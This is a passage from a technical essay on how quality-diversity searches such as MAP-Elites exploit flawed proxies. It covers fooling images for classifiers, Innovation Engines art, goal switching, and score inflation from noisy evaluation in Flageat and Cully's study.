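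Nguyen and colleagues report that using MAP-Elites instead of evolving towards one class at a time did not affect their results. They also produced fooling images by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the classifier's confidence. Both findings suggest that optimizing for confidence was enough to produce severe exploits. However, they did not publish the data from the single-class comparison, so it is unclear how closely the confidence scores matched.

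Diversity could hardly make the digit classifier's exploits worse, because confidence cannot exceed 100 percent and an image that nobody can recognize is already close to worthless. A wider search could only add more images of the same severity. Nguyen and colleagues found a great variety of exploits. The highest-scoring images for related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, were often similar within one run, but another run would produce a different type of image for the same classes. The classifier in those runs therefore had many separate flaws, and chance influenced which one a run exploited.

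They also tried to repair the digit classifier by adding fooling images to its training data under a new label. The retrained classifier learned to recognize those images, but evolution then found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. These results come from classifiers more than a decade old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how easily a current one would fail.

### Innovation Engines

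The same three researchers also used this kind of search to make art. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, describes an Innovation Engine as an evolutionary search for variety combined with a neural network that recognizes new kinds of thing and judges their quality. The first version used MAP-Elites, the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the pattern encoding. Many of its images resembled creative depictions of real objects, and a competitive university art show accepted the work and gave it an award.

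Very similar images therefore count as severe exploits or as successes, depending on the goal. The images mostly fail if a person should be able to name the object without help, but many do much better if they only have to resemble the object once the person is told what it is. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this too. Their starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and their baseball image had red stitching on a white background.

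#### Asking people about the evolved objects

Lehman, Risi and Clune tested the more lenient goal on evolved three-dimensional objects. Their program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the network's confidence scores, which makes the proxy harder to exploit from a single angle. An object that scores 0.99 from five angles and 0.01 from the sixth averages 0.83, but the product of its scores is less than 0.01.

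In two long runs, only 18.2 and 15.1 percent of the archive's classes ended with an object whose proxy score averaged more than 0.85 across its pictures. The search often made little progress on very specific classes, such as a single breed of dog.

The researchers then asked 23 people to answer 20 questions about classes in which evolution had reached high confidence. Each question named a class and showed three objects: one that the network assigned to that class with more than 95 percent confidence, one with about 20 percent, and one that it confidently assigned to a different class. People generally ranked the objects in the same order as the network, and the object from the other class was not their collective favourite in any question.

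This is evidence that the proxy still tracked resemblance at high scores. But the significance test Lehman and colleagues report compares the high- and moderate-confidence objects with the object from the other class, not with each other. So it doesn't show how much resemblance the search gained as confidence rose from 20 to 95 percent, the range where a proxy might start to fail.

Other results suggest that some of the confidence had little to do with the objects. The network's scores rose significantly when the background colour could also evolve. When the researchers 3D-printed five objects and photographed them, the network's first choice was correct only for the starfish. It called the jellyfish a conch and the hammerhead shark a hammer, and ranked the correct labels fifth and eighth. Ranking the correct label in the top ten out of 1,000 is still far better than chance, so the objects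 had kept some of their recognizable features.

None of these results compares the 1,000-class search with a search for one class, so they cannot show whether diversity raised or lowered severity.

### Goal switching

A search over many classes may reach higher scores because, in MAP-Elites, the offspring of one class's champion can become the champion of another, which researchers call goal switching. An image that would lead to no further improvement in its own class can survive because it scores well in another, and its descendants may later return to the original class with a higher score.

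Suppose an image needs two changes to score highly for its class, but either change alone lowers its score. Each change has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in any mutation. A search for only that class rejects an image with just one of the changes, so both have to occur in the same mutation, which takes about a million evaluations on average.

In MAP-Elites, one of the halfway images might survive as the champion of another class. With 1,000 champions, each becomes a parent about once in 1,000 evaluations, so each of the two changes takes about a million evaluations and the whole route takes about two million. That is slower than a separate search for one class, but the same evaluations also search for images in the other 999. If every class had a similar obstacle, separate searches would need about a billion evaluations in total.

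The comparison therefore depends on the budget. A single-class search does well with a million evaluations for each class, but MAP-Elites gets much further when all 1,000 classes share a few million. In this example, goal switching makes the search more efficient without raising the highest possible score.

*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) offers some experimental support. It describes MOVE, an algorithm similar to MAP-Elites in which each cell holds the solution that does best on a different subset of the objectives. On an image task with 14 objectives, MOVE outperformed a simple single-objective search, even with as few as 50 stored solutions. Its performance relied on parents producing offspring that won a different cell.

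*AI-GAs* describes another possible benefit of diversity-driven search. A search for one objective accepts any change that immediately raises the score, much as a programmer might add quick fixes until the code is hard to modify. In Innovation Engines, goal switching produced images with significantly more compact and adaptable encodings.

Both effects could raise the proxy score, but neither determines how the goal value changes. Goal switching improves the result if the obstacle lies on the way to a recognizable starfish, but makes the exploit more severe if it lies on the way to a pattern that merely contains the features the classifier detects.

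### Later image searches

*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) includes a rough comparison of image searches with and without diversity. Both searched the images that StyleGAN, an image generator, could produce and used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text description. One used Adam, a standard optimizer, to maximize the CLIP score alone, while the other was a quality-diversity search.

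With Adam, the images gradually became unrealistic. In the quality-diversity search, several images from partway through looked better than the final ones but had lower CLIP scores. In both searches, a higher proxy score could therefore come with a worse image.

The researchers judged the best images from the two searches to be similar in quality, but only after excluding Adam's unrealistic images, so the comparison does not show which search's failures were worse. It does show that images could deteriorate even when the search did not reward diversity, and that rewarding diversity did not reliably prevent this.

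In the fooling-image experiments, one network both assigned each image to a class and scored its quality, so a single mistake could put an image in the wrong cell and give it the score it needed to stay there. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies MAP-Elites to sounds, separates the two tasks. It defines the cells using automatic methods that compress sounds into a few numbers, and scores quality using independent measures, such as similarity to a reference sound.

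This separation should make it harder for one error to do both kinds of damage, but it does not make the quality score more accurate. A sound whose quality score is too high could still win whichever cell it falls into.

### Scores inflated by luck

An archive can contain badly overrated solutions even when the proxy has no systematic flaw. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) studies tasks in which the same solution gets a different score each time it is tested. For example, a walking robot may start each test in a slightly different position. MAP-Elites normally tests a solution once and keeps it until another in the same cell scores higher, so a solution that got a lucky score can stay in the archive for the rest of the search.

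Suppose every solution in a cell has a true value of 10, and each measurement adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The more solutions compete for the cell, the luckier the winner has to be:

| Solutions tested in the cell | Average recorded score | True value | Share of the score due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0% |
| 10 | 11.5 | 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 10 | 20% |
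| 1,000 | 13.2 | 10 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 10 | 28% |

The scores in the archive rise throughout the search, although the solutions do not get better. If the search tests 100 solutions in each of 1,000 cells, a typical entry's score is 2.5 points too high. Dividing the search into cells does not change which solution scores highest or how inflated its score is, but it leaves the designer with 1,000 inflated scores instead of one.

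#### Testing the archive again

Flageat and Cully measured the inflation by testing every stored solution another 512 times, then rebuilding the archive with each solution's median score and median traits. They defined loss as the fraction of the archive's total score that disappears when it is rebuilt. In the example above, the last column of the table shows this fraction.

The study compared seven algorithms on four simulated robot tasks: a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". MAP-Elites consistently lost the largest share of its score, except on the ant task, where the random baseline did not lose significantly less. The baseline used the same kind of archive but generated new random solutions instead of mutating stored ones. It lost significantly less than MAP-Elites on the other three tasks, and on the walker task its archive was also better after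 correction.

Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps producing variations on the same solutions, so it effectively tests similar solutions repeatedly until one scores well by luck. Both algorithms kept a diverse archive and stored the highest-scoring solution in each cell, but only MAP-Elites generated new solutions from the stored ones. The extra inflation therefore came from repeatedly refining stored solutions, not from keeping a variety of them. The study did not include a search without an archive, so it cannot show how much inflation ordinary optimization would have produced.

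#### Luck in the descriptor

Noise can also affect the traits that decide which cell a solution belongs to, so the diversity mechanism itself causes an error. Suppose a robot's walking style varies so much between tests that near-copies of one controller land in ten different cells. The archive then appears to contain ten kinds of walking, but repeated testing might place all ten solutions in the same cell and leave the other nine empty.

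Flageat and Cully cite earlier work showing that MAP-Elites favours such erratic solutions because they spread easily across the archive. A lucky measurement can also put a solution in a hard-to-reach cell, where it may have little competition. An ordinary search for the highest score has no cells, so it does not have this particular problem. The problem reduces the archive's variety and reliability, but it does not necessarily widen the gap between proxy and goal for the top-scoring solution.

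#### Why this is regressional Goodhart

This inflation is regressional Goodhart, not extremal. Every solution in the table's example has the same true value and error distribution, so the inflation comes only from the search keeping the best of many measurements.

Noise can still make selection harmful when some solutions' scores vary more than others', because a worse controller with more variable scores can displace a better one. Much the same happens in best-of-N sampling, where wrong answers with highly variable scores can overtake correct ones. This could help explain why random generation did better than MAP-Elites on the walker task, where some controllers coped with the varying start much better than others.

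More testing can correct both kinds of error, but it leaves fewer evaluations for new solutions. Testing every new solution several times and averaging the results worked surprisingly poorly. Flageat and Cully suggest that this rejected unreliable early solutions that could have led to good ones. Two of their methods instead admit new solutions and keep retesting those already in the archive. These did best on the ant task, the most difficult of the four.

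On the other three tasks, the best method was usually Deep-Grid, an existing algorithm that keeps several solutions in each cell and lets a new solution replace any of them, regardless of score. A solution that scored well by luck can therefore still be replaced. But Deep-Grid can also discard its best solutions, which makes it slower to settle on them.

Retesting would not have exposed the fooling images. A classifier that gives an unrecognizable image 99.99 percent confidence will normally give it the same score again, because the error comes from what the classifier has learned and not from measurement noise. Designers can repeat a test to find scores that were probably lucky, since those fall, but a score that stays high could belong to a good solution or an exploit, and they have to check the solution against the goal to find out which.
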